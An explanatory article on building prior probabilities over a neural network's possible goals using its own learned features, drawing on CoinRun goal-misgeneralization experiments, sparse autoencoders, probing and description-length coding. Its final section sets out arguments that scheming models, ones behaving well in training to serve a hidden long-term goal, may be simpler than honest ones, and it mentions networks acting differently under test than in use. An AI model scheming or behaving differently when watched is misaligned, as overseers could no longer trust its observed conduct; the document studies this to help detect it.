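# Goal priors built on a network's own learned features

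## What is a goal prior, and why define it on a network's own features?

A goal prior is the probability that an analyst gives to each goal a trained neural network might be pursuing, before taking the network's behaviour into account. Analysts need one because behaviour rarely shows which goal a network is pursuing. If a network does well in training, its behaviour fits the goal its designers intended, but it usually fits several other goals too, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Most priors favour simple goals, and a goal is simple or complicated only relative to some vocabulary. One proposal is to use the network's own learned features, the properties of its input that it came to represent during training, as that vocabulary instead of a list of human concepts. The pieces of such a prior exist in separate published studies, but nobody appears to have published a complete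 one.

### A coin at the end of the level

The standard example of the problem comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and the only source of reward is a coin at the far right. Hitting any of the obstacles in between ends the level.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this game by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to increase the reward it earns. In every training level the coin sat at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agent generally ignored it and continued competently to the end of the level.

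An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, since the coin tends to lie on the way. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect better dodging of monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also repeated the experiment and found the same preference for the end of the level.

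"Get the coin" and "go right" are two candidate goals, meaning two hypotheses about what the network is pursuing, each of which one can write as a function that scores outcomes. Let $\tau$ stand for a record of the agent's play. Bayes' rule relates the two candidates in one line:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\tau)}{P(\text{coin}\mid\tau)}=\frac{P(\tau\mid\text{right})}{P(\tau\mid\text{coin})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{coin})}$$

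The likelihood, $P(\tau\mid\text{coin})$, is the probability of seeing this play from an agent whose goal is the coin. $P(\text{coin})$ is the prior. The posterior, on the left of the equation, is what the analyst should believe after watching. In the training levels both goals call for the same moves, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many levels the analyst watches, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

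Moving the coin changes this quickly. Suppose a coin-seeking agent would miss the coin in 5% of the altered levels and a right-seeking agent in 45%. Each miss multiplies the odds on "go right" by nine, and each catch multiplies them by about 0.58. Four misses in ten levels, close to the rate in the follow-up, multiply the odds by roughly 250, enough to outweigh most priors.

Running more tests doesn't remove the need for a prior, partly because people want to know what a network will do before it meets a situation that reveals its goal, and partly because a test separates only the candidates that somebody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues tested a third candidate, that the agent might have been heading for the tall wall beside the coin. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, which counts against the wall as its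 target. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions at the wall. Even in this small game, two parts of one trained network had learned different proxies for the coin, and researchers needed an experiment designed for the purpose to discover it.

Langosco and colleagues wrote down the same rule for inferring a posterior over goals. In the toy grid where they could compute everything, they gave every square the same prior probability of being the target. For anything larger, they acknowledged that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

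### Simplicity needs a language

The usual goal prior favours simple goals. There is some reason to expect this to work, since training itself seems to favour some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn substitute goals that rest on simpler features, or on features that the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) favour.

One way to measure simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a given language. A goal whose description is $L$ bits long can be given a weight of $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no codeword in the language is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most 1 and can be rescaled into probabilities. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer.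 The same limit applies to goals, so only a few can have the short descriptions that a high prior requires.

The language determines which goals get short codes. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the most basic case, in which the language is a numbered list of functions. "Function 23" is then simple and "function 4341134" is not, but reordering the list could reverse this. Changing the language can likewise reverse which of the two CoinRun goals is simpler. The bit counts below are invented, but the definition allows all of them.

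| Language | "Go right" | "Get the coin" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight game words at 3 bits each | 3 bits | 3 bits | even |
| Screen coordinates and pixel colours, with no word for "coin" | 3 bits | 13 bits | 1,024 to 1 for "go right" |
| A code with a one-bit word for "coin" | 6 bits | 1 bit | 32 to 1 for "get the coin" |

The invariance theorem is a well-known reply to this worry, but it doesn't resolve it for goals. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that print a given sequence differ by at most a constant, however long the sequence grows. With enough data, the choice of language therefore stops mattering. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that when the data are short, the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. "Go right" and "get the coin" are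 both short, so a constant of a few dozen bits would outweigh the difference between their lengths. More data from the training levels cannot help, because both goals predict that data equally well.

### What a list of human concepts gets wrong

An analyst could define simplicity in human terms by listing the concepts a person would use to describe the game (coin, wall, enemy, right, left) and counting a goal as simple if describing it takes few of them. This is the obvious approach, but it has two problems.

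A prior that favors goals with short English descriptions puts weight on goals that the network cannot represent. For example, "Get the coin on every second level" is short in English, so it would get a fairly high prior, but the CoinRun agent could not pursue it. The agent's network has no memory and receives one frame of the game at a time, so it cannot distinguish odd-numbered levels from even-numbered ones.

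The opposite error is to give no weight to a goal that the network can represent but people have no word for. There is a concrete example from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

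They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units take on for a given input. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, and for a given position the search prefers one line of play to others. Schut and colleagues looked for a vector $v$ satisfying

$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\geq\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step } t,$$

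where $z_t^{+}$ holds the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along a worse one. Among the vectors that qualified they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, which tends to leave most entries at zero. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.) No human label enters the procedure. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, hoping to catch ideas that the program had learned late.

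Most of the resulting vectors were useless, and two filters removed them. The first used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept. It trained on examples of the concept, and the vector was kept only if it could then find the right moves in new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter rebuilt each vector from directions typical of AlphaZero's games and again from directions typical of human games, and kept only the vectors that the AlphaZero directions rebuilt better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

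Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Counting AlphaZero's choice as the correct answer, their scores rose from 0 to 5 of 12, from 4 to 7 of 12, from 3 to 5 of 12, and from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Together, they got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying AlphaZero's continuations and 24 of 51 after. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level on three and fell on two.

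Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. All four players received the teaching, so there is no untaught group for comparison. The later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although players that strong already do so.

The more telling result for goal priors is that Schut and colleagues could only loosely describe one of AlphaZero's concepts in words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero provokes a small pawn weakness that later makes a queen sacrifice sound. In another puzzle that exemplifies the same concept, it makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unconventional pawn sacrifice. The researchers described the concept as roughly improving the pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admitted that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common from AlphaZero's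 perspective. An analyst working from a list of chess terms would not find this concept on the list.

Combining the list's existing terms would not remove the need for this entry. The concept has measurable links to familiar ones such as space and recapture, so a long enough formula in human terms might approximate it. But the formula for a goal that the network represents as one direction would take a paragraph to write, and because the prior halves with each bit, it would be close to zero. A better objection to the example is that AlphaZero was trained to win games, so these concepts are at most intermediate aims. The study shows that a network can plan with ideas people have no names for, but it does not show a network whose final goal is one of them.

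AlphaZero's representations partly overlap with human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations. The overlap may depend on the layer. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They could detect six human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deep layers, which are closer to the move choice. They interpret the decline as a shift towards alien representations, but it might also mean that the concepts are still there in a form their methods could not detect.

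*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) concludes that, because human and machine concepts differ, people will have to coin new words for what machines represent. A goal prior needs only a way to pick out the network's concepts and measure how much complexity each adds to a goal. A direction in activation space is enough for that, even if nobody names it.

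### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A learned feature is a property of the input that a network came to represent in training. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction. For the linear case, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines the feature's value on a given input as the inner product $\langle v, h\rangle$ of a fixed direction $v$ with the activation vector $h$. A feature dictionary is the set of features that an analyst extracts from a network and uses to express candidate goals.

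An analyst who already knows what to look for can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a named property. To look for a coin feature in the CoinRun agent, one would label a few thousand frames as showing a coin or not, record the activations for each frame, and fit a linear classifier, whose weights give a direction in activation space. But a probe can succeed on a property the network never uses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a linear probe can read many properties even from a randomly initialised network. The analyst also has to name a property before training a probe for it, so this method would never have found AlphaZero's unnamed concepts.

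A sparse autoencoder needs no names. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of many, and it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\sigma(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c.$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a matrix $U$, adds a bias $b$ and applies a function $\sigma$, often one that sets negative numbers to zero. The result $z$ is a list of numbers, each the value of one latent. The decoder multiplies each column of $D$ by the value of its latent, then adds up the results and an offset $c$ to produce the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training keeps the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small and the number of active latents low. The list $z$ is usually far longer than $h$ because networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

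A plane with three directions, an example that Shi and colleagues use, is small enough to work by hand. Put the directions at 120° to one another,

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\quad d_2=(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),\quad d_3=(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}),$$

and call them "coin", "wall" and "enemy" for the sake of the example. Let $D$ have these as its columns, let $U$ be its transpose, and set both biases to zero. A frame with only a coin in it, at strength 2, produces $h=(2,0)$. The encoder computes $Uh=(2,-1,-1)$, the negative entries become zero, and $z=(2,0,0)$. The decoder returns $(2,0)$, a perfect reconstruction with one active latent, even though three features share two dimensions.

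If a coin and a wall appear together, each at strength 1, the activation is $h=d_1+d_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The encoder gives $z=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, and the reconstruction is only half of $h$. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, so $h$ is zero, the same as for an empty frame. The method therefore relies on features being sparse, meaning few are active at once.

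In a real network, unlike in this example, the directions are not known from the start, and the analyst also has to choose how many latents to allow. A latent therefore may or may not match a feature that the network uses, so Shi and colleagues use "latent" for a unit of the autoencoder and "feature" for what the network represents.

The proposal is to write each candidate goal as a function of the network's own learned features, found with probes or as the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The longer a goal's description in terms of these features, the lower its prior probability. Goals that the network has no features for then need long descriptions or can't be written at all, while a goal that depends on a feature we have no name for can have a description as short as that of "get the coin". However, different feature dictionaries for the same network can give the same goal different description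 lengths, and a prior taken from the trained network may be circular.

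## How is a goal written in a network's features and given a prior weight?

To build such a prior, an analyst starts with a feature map $\phi$, a function that takes an outcome $x$ and returns a list of $N$ numbers, one per feature. For the CoinRun agent, $\phi(x)$ could hold the values of a sparse autoencoder's latents on the frame $x$. A candidate goal is then a list of $N$ weights, $\theta$, and its score for an outcome is the weighted sum

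$$R(x)=\theta\cdot\phi(x)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

Suppose three features track whether the agent touches the coin, what fraction of the level it covers from left to right, and whether it touches an enemy. "Get the coin" is $\theta=(1,0,0)$ and "go right" is $\theta=(0,1,0)$. A completed training level gives $\phi=(1,1,0)$, which scores 1 under both goals. If the coin is moved to the middle, an agent that picks it up finishes at $(1,\tfrac12,0)$ and an agent that runs past it finishes at $(0,1,0)$. These outcomes score 1 and 0 under "get the coin", and ½ and 1 under "go right".

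Weighted sums are a standard form for rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is optimising from its behaviour. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim use features that the researcher supplies, such as one for each region of a grid. To score a whole run, they total each feature over time, with later steps counting for less, and then weight the totals. An analyst can therefore compute the totals once and reuse them for every candidate goal.

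Researchers have also replaced the supplied features with learned ones. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's own embeddings, with a Gaussian prior on the weights. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder's latents. Zhang and colleagues attached the autoencoder's encoder to the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, discarded the later layers, and trained one weight per latent on pairs of answers that people had ranked. A latent for calculations and programming, for example, received a weight of about +0.0008. An answer's score is the weighted sum of its latents at the final token, which is the formula above with $\phi$ taken from an autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues built this score to train other models, not to find out what a network pursues, so they needed no prior over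 goals.

The formula hides a choice between latents and directions. If an autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector as $Dz+c$, then a goal that scores activations along a direction $w$ becomes

$$w\cdot h\;\approx\;\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)\,z_i + w\cdot c,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this identity to split a reward inferred from a model's behaviour into contributions from latents, though their autoencoder reads the separate network that holds the reward and not the model itself. In the earlier example of three directions at 120° in a plane, let $w$ be the coin direction. Its products with the three columns are 1, −½ and −½, so "activation along the coin direction" is a goal that favours coins and counts against walls and enemies. The goal "coin latent" has weights $(1,0,0)$. The two agree on a frame with only a coin in it,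 but a frame with only a wall scores −½ on one and 0 on the other. In a dictionary of thousands of overlapping directions, a single direction will usually have some weight on almost every latent, and a prior that favours few latents will then rate it as very complicated.

Everything so far comes from published work. The 1,024-feature dictionary in the calculations below and the CoinRun numbers are invented for illustration.

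### Counting the bits

There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ features out of $N$, so naming one particular set takes $\log_2\binom{N}{k}$ bits. The weights take some more, and the total length $L$ sets the prior weight $2^{-L}$ as before. For the weights, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Multitask Feature Selection* (2009) allows 2 bits per coefficient. With 1,024 features the costs are:

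| Features in the goal | Bits to name them | Odds in favour of a one-feature goal | Bits with weights | Odds with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | even | 12.0 | even |
| 2 | 19.0 | 512 to 1 | 23.0 | 2,046 to 1 |
| 5 | 43.1 | 9 billion to 1 | 53.1 | 2.3 trillion to 1 |

Naming five features takes 43 bits rather than 50 because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. An ordered list would use another 6.9 bits to specify one of 120 possible orders. The weights matter less than the names here, and *Transfer Learning Using Feature Selection* (2009) mentions a rule that often uses no bits for the weights, on the assumption that the dictionary is so large that naming the features takes most of the bits.

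The table leaves out the bits needed to tell the decoder how many features to expect. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, send the number $k$ first, using a code of the same length for every value from 0 to $N$, which here adds 10 bits to every goal. This constant doesn't change the odds between two particular goals, but it gives all the one-feature goals together the same prior probability as all the 500-feature goals together, and about half of the total goes to goals with more than 512 features. An analyst who expects a simple goal should use more bits for larger values of $k$. *Transfer Learning Using Feature Selection* does this with a code for whole numbers that uses 1 bit more for two than for one and 3.8 bits more for five, which makes the five-feature goals together 14 times less probable than the one-feature goals together.

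If a goal uses 1,023 of the 1,024 features, naming them also takes only 10 bits, since naming the one left out is enough. The goal is complicated because its weights take 2,046 bits.

Grünwald and Roos caution that, in their use, a short code for sparse models expresses a hope that a few features will predict well enough, and need not express a belief that the truth is sparse. This matters more for goals than for their own subject, because the analyst will read the result as the probability that a network pursues something. A goal prior therefore has to express the belief, and that belief needs support beyond the code lengths.

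In a list of eight human concepts, each concept takes 3 bits, so a goal that combines five takes 15. A goal that takes 3 bits in this list and 10 in the learned features has not become less likely, because every goal in the larger dictionary needs at least 10 bits. Only odds within the same language are meaningful. A goal that the network represents with one feature may need eight human concepts to describe. In human concepts it then takes 24 bits, against 3 for "get the coin", and the odds against it are 2 million to 1. In learned features both goals take 10 bits and the odds are even. The odds can also shift against a goal with a one-word human name, if the network spreads that concept over several features.

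How sparse a goal is depends on what the analyst counts. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, counting the state-action transitions that carry a reward. By that measure, a reward for every step to the right is complicated because it is non-zero across the whole level, though it may take only one entry in a feature dictionary.

### Putting a distribution on the weights

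Counting bits works for goals that use a few features at a few strengths. If the weights can take any value, the analyst needs a probability distribution over $\theta$. Choi and Kim suggest a uniform distribution when one knows only the range of the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when one expects values near some particular number. Around zero, these last two are

$$p_{\text{Gauss}}(\theta)\propto e^{-\sum_i\theta_i^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad p_{\text{Laplace}}(\theta)\propto e^{-\sum_i|\theta_i|/b}.$$

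A spike-and-slab prior sets each weight to exactly zero with probability $1-\pi$ (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution (the slab).

One goal has weight 1 on a single feature, and another has weight 0.1 on each of a hundred features. Their squared weights both sum to 1, so the Gaussian prior makes them equally probable. Their absolute weights sum to 1 and 10 respectively, so a Laplace prior with $b=1$ makes the first goal about 8,100 times as probable as the second. Under a spike-and-slab prior with $\pi=1/1024$, each additional feature divides the probability by 1,023, a penalty of about 10 bits. This prior is nearly the same as the counting scheme, with about one feature expected to be in use.

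In CoinRun's training levels the coin and the wall always appear together, so "coin", "wall" and "half coin, half wall" all fit the agent's play equally well. The Gaussian prior gives the mixture 1.28 times the density of either single-feature goal when $\sigma=1$, because two weights of one half have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. The Laplace prior gives all three goals the same density. The spike-and-slab prior favours the coin alone over the pair by about 1,000 to 1, before accounting for the sizes of the weights. It isn't obvious that the mixture should be penalised so heavily, since Langosco and colleagues found that one part of their agent assigned value to the wall while another part steered the agent straight through it.

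Another drawback of the Gaussian is that, if it has the same spread in every direction, it doesn't distinguish the network's features from other directions in the same space. Its value depends only on the length of $\theta$, so an analyst could replace the learned features with rotated mixtures of them and get the same prior. Both sparse priors depend on the axes, so only they make use of the particular features in the dictionary.

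The Laplace and spike-and-slab priors differ in how easy they are to compute with. Under the Laplace prior, finding the single most probable goal is a continuous optimisation problem, known in statistics as the lasso, and needs no search over sets of features. The penalty on each weight has a kink at zero, which sets many weights to exactly zero. But *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) finds that samples from a spike-and-slab posterior are truly sparse and that its nonzero terms are much easier to identify than those under a Laplace prior. However, the spike-and-slab prior requires a search over every possible set of features, and a dictionary of 1,024 features has $2^{1024}$ such sets. One compromise, described in *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021), is a soft spike, which replaces the exact zero with a narrow hump around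 zero and so makes a standard sampling procedure available. Another, reviewed in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020), is a prior that mixes two Laplace distributions, one narrow and one wide. Making the two equal gives the lasso, and narrowing one without limit gives the exact spike.

Averaging over the posterior can produce a goal that fits the behaviour badly, whatever the prior. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row, where the best policy always heads for a large reward at the right-hand end. They centred the prior on the true rewards and gave the method perfect behaviour to learn from. The average of the posterior still led to the wrong action in the leftmost state, because it includes infinitely many rewards that conflict with the behaviour. The single most probable reward led to the correct action in every state.

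### Measuring how quickly a probe learns a feature

The counting scheme assigns 10 bits to every feature, however faint or prominent it is in the network. The number of bits could instead depend on the feature's extractability, which is how easily a probe can learn to read it from the activations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure extractability in bits by imagining a sender and a receiver. Both have the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$, but only the sender has the labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, which here might indicate whether each frame shows a coin. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure.

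The sender transmits a first small block of labels with no model, at $\log_2 c$ bits each when there are $c$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, so that a label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the labels run out. With blocks ending at $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$ and $p_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, the length of this online code is

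$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 c-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

The sender never transmits the probe's weights. A feature that a probe learns from a few examples gets a short code because most of the labels travel cheaply. With invented figures for 1,000 frames:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Easy feature | Hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 10 bits | 10 bits |
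| 11–100 | 10 labels | 45 bits | 81 bits |
| 101–1,000 | 100 labels | 90 bits | 360 bits |
| Total | | 145 bits | 451 bits |

Description length can separate features that accuracy fails to distinguish. Voita and Titov trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model, and compared them with probes for a control task in which each word had a randomly assigned tag. On the model's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the control task, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the control labels took 302 thousand bits to encode and the real ones 173 thousand. One layer up, the figures were 515 thousand and 96 thousand. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the lowest layer ranked the two tasks wrongly eight times, while description length ranked them correctly every time. Description length also helps with the worry that a probe can read properties from an untrained network. In a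 further test on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% for a trained ELMo and 95.7% for a randomly initialised one, but the description lengths were 192 thousand bits for the trained network and 294 thousand for the other.

Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly, and got lengths similar to the online code's. The two codes may not always agree, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which variational codes often gave loose bounds and online codes much tighter ones.

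The prior $2^{-L_{\text{online}}}$, taken directly from the bit count, is too strong to use. The two invented features differ by 306 bits, so the odds between them would be $2^{306}$ to 1, and no amount of behaviour anyone could collect would shift them. The count also depends on the labelled dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) points out that if the activations leave any uncertainty about the labels, the count grows without limit as the dataset grows. It proposes subtracting the bits that a fixed predictor of a chosen quality would need, which leaves a bounded quantity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes a similar subtraction to estimate the description length of the final model alone. By this estimate, a model is simple if training reaches it quickly.

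Subtraction removes the dependence on dataset size, but the odds remain enormous. If the final probe needs 50 bits for the 1,000 labels in either case, the remainders are 95 and 401 bits, still 306 bits apart. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) compares features by the ratio of their code lengths, which would be 3.1 here, but a ratio is not a probability either. An analyst could give each feature a weight of $2^{-\beta L}$ for some small $\beta$ and rescale the weights to sum to 1. With $\beta=0.01$, the easy feature is about eight times as probable as the hard one. The probing procedure doesn't determine $\beta$, so its value would have to come from evidence about which features trained networks end up pursuing.

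If a property appears in one frame in a hundred, a probe that has learned only how rare the property is can encode 1,000 labels in about 81 bits. That is fewer than the 145 bits for the easy feature in the table, so the analyst has to balance the labels before comparing features. The scheme also needs labels for every feature, so it leaves out unnamed ones like AlphaZero's.

### The quantity behind all three

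Each of these schemes approximates the conditional complexity $K(\text{goal}\mid\text{network})$, the length of the shortest program that outputs the goal when given the network. Conditioning on the network lets a goal reuse concepts the network already has. For example, a program for "get the coin" need not define a coin, because it can run the network to a certain layer and return the value of a certain latent. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a toy analysis by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that approximates the complexity of a trained model as the sum of the complexities of its world model, its optimisation procedure and its goal. If all the candidates share the first two parts, they differ in complexity only by their goals.

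*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which weights environments by $2^{-K}$ in defining machine intelligence, names the main drawback of $K$: nobody can compute it, only approximate it. What an analyst can find are upper bounds. For a goal with code length $L(\theta)$ in some dictionary,

$$K(\text{goal}\mid\text{network})\;\leq\;L(\theta)+K(\text{dictionary}\mid\text{network})+\text{constant}.$$

The middle term can be large, since a program must either include the autoencoder's weights or retrain it on data that the network doesn't contain. The term is the same for every goal in the dictionary, so it cancels when the analyst compares two of them, but not when the analyst compares one of them with a goal written some other way, such as a direction found by a probe.

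A distribution over weights becomes a code once the analyst rounds the weights to a fixed precision. With weights rounded to the nearest sixteenth, a zero weight takes 5.3 bits under a Gaussian with $\sigma=1$, so a goal with one active feature out of 1,024 takes more than 5,400 bits. The spike-and-slab prior codes the same goal in about 17.5 bits. Nearly all of the Gaussian's bits are common to every goal and cancel in the odds, so the Gaussian gives a sparse goal little advantage.

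*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) shows that the online code's length plus the complexity of the learning procedure is an upper bound on the complexity of the data. According to *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), the bound is tight if the final model compresses the data well and feeding examples to the learner is an efficient way to transmit the model. Researchers had long assumed that the online code's extra length over the final model's own code measures the model's description length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that the extra length is an upper bound on the description length of the trained parameters, relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

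Upper bounds on description length don't settle which of two goals is simpler. A goal with a 43-bit description may also have a 12-bit one that the analyst has missed, and a long description may only mean that the dictionary is poorly suited to the goal.

Even the exact value of $K$ would make a poor prior without some restriction on what counts as a goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers explanations of behaviour that pair a reward with a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. It proves that the simplest pairs compatible with a human's behaviour include degenerate ones, and that any reasonable pair has a rival of similar complexity with the opposite reward. The problem of degenerate explanations is plainer when the prior is conditioned on the network, because "output whatever this network outputs" is then a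 very short program that fits all of the network's behaviour perfectly but explains nothing. Requiring the goal to be a weighted sum of internal features mostly rules out this program. It doesn't rule out the opposite reward, because $-\theta$ takes exactly as many bits as $\theta$. To do that, the analyst has to assume that the network is trying to raise the score and not to lower it.

### Goals that a weighted sum cannot express

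In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun tested a grid world with a simple reward that a linear goal cannot represent. The reward is positive near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero elsewhere. Let $a$ be 1 when the agent is near colour 1 and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for colour 2. Since being near colour 2 alone earns nothing, $b$ must have weight zero. The weight on $a$ would then have to be negative when $b=0$ and positive when $b=1$, which no single weight can be. A Laplace prior improved the linear method they tried, but it still could not represent this reward. Given 16 or more example paths, their nonlinear method consistently found rewards that performed as well as the true one.

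The goal becomes linear again if the dictionary includes the product $ab$, as in $R=-a+2ab$. Adding every product of two features to a dictionary of 1,024 gives 524,800 entries. Specifying a one-entry goal then takes 19 bits instead of 10, and this two-entry goal takes 37 bits, not counting its weights. It would take far fewer bits if the network already had a latent for "near both colours".

Goals that hold only in some contexts have the same problem, because $\theta$ is the same in every situation. "Get the coin on dark levels and go right on bright ones" needs products of features, or a language with an "if". In such a language, naming the condition and the two goals takes about 30 bits, which makes the combination a million times less probable than either goal alone. A network that pursues one thing under test and another in use has a goal of this form, so an analyst looking for such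 a network should decide deliberately whether to start at a million to one against it. An online code doesn't avoid the problem, because it assigns code lengths to the features but doesn't specify how a goal combines them.

The hardest goals to include concern outcomes far from anything the network is now processing, because $\phi(x)$ is defined only for an $x$ that can be fed to the network. Bou and colleagues treat each prompt and answer as a complete episode, so their reward scores only the text of the answer, not what happens afterwards. Suppose a language model has a feature that is active when it processes text about a patient's recovery. A weight on that feature describes a preference for text about recovery. To describe a preference for the patient actually recovering, the analyst would need a model of how answers affect patients and a way to compute the feature for outcomes that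 nobody has yet described to the network. Even then, a probe or autoencoder fitted to today's activations might measure the feature incorrectly in situations unlike those it was fitted on.

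## Are some goals still simpler than others once the concepts have been learned?

In the counting scheme, naming one of 1,024 features takes 10 bits, whether the feature tracks a coin or something as intricate as honesty. The network has already learned the concepts, so a goal only has to refer to them. A simplicity prior favours single-feature goals that need fewer extra bits or parameters to turn a learned concept into the object of the goal, and can't favour one over another if they all need the same number.

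AI safety researchers have discussed pointer costs mostly in debates about schemers, which are models that behave well in training only because doing so serves some other long-term goal. A schemer and an honest model look the same in training, so several researchers have asked which of them has the simpler goal. Their answers rely on estimates and toy models rather than measured pointer costs.

### The pointer argument

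In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk he published in 2022, Hubinger argued that schemers are simpler. The toy analysis mentioned earlier comes from this talk. Its models share a world model and an optimisation procedure and differ only in their goals. Hubinger gives them the same world model because he assumes that training is so demanding that any successful model must understand the world, including what its designers want.

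Hubinger compares three models that all perform perfectly in training. The first has the designers' objective written out in its weights. The second has a pointer, meaning instructions for finding that objective in its world model. The third, a schemer, has a different long-term goal, such as getting gold coins, and works out as it runs that pleasing its designers is currently the best way to achieve it. The first model has to encode the whole objective and the second an accurate pointer to it, so both need more bits as the objective gets more complicated. The schemer only has to encode the simplest long-term goal available. Hubinger concludes that if the objective is complicated enough, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

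An accurate pointer can be long because short ones tend to be slightly wrong. In Hubinger's example, a duckling takes the first thing it sees to be its mother. This simple rule fails for a duckling raised by humans, and fixing it takes further facts about mothers. Similarly, "do what this person says" and "do what the person in that chair says" may agree for most of training. A network might have a latent for each of these and none that exactly matches what its designers want. An accurate goal would then need several features and perhaps a condition, while "gold coins" needs only one feature.

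In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues say that the relevant measure is roughly "description complexity given a good world model". This is close to the conditional complexity $K(\text{goal}\mid\text{network})$ discussed earlier, except that it takes only the world model as given. By this measure, they argue, the goal of predicting the next word of a text is very simple, because nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world. Once a model has done that, "minimise the prediction error" takes very few bits to encode. They think this goal can be about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. "Satisfy human preferences" remains complex even with a perfect world model, because something has to specify how to get from the basic facts about the world to what people prefer. Pointing to human preferences in the world model takes fewer bits than spelling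 this out, but may still take many.

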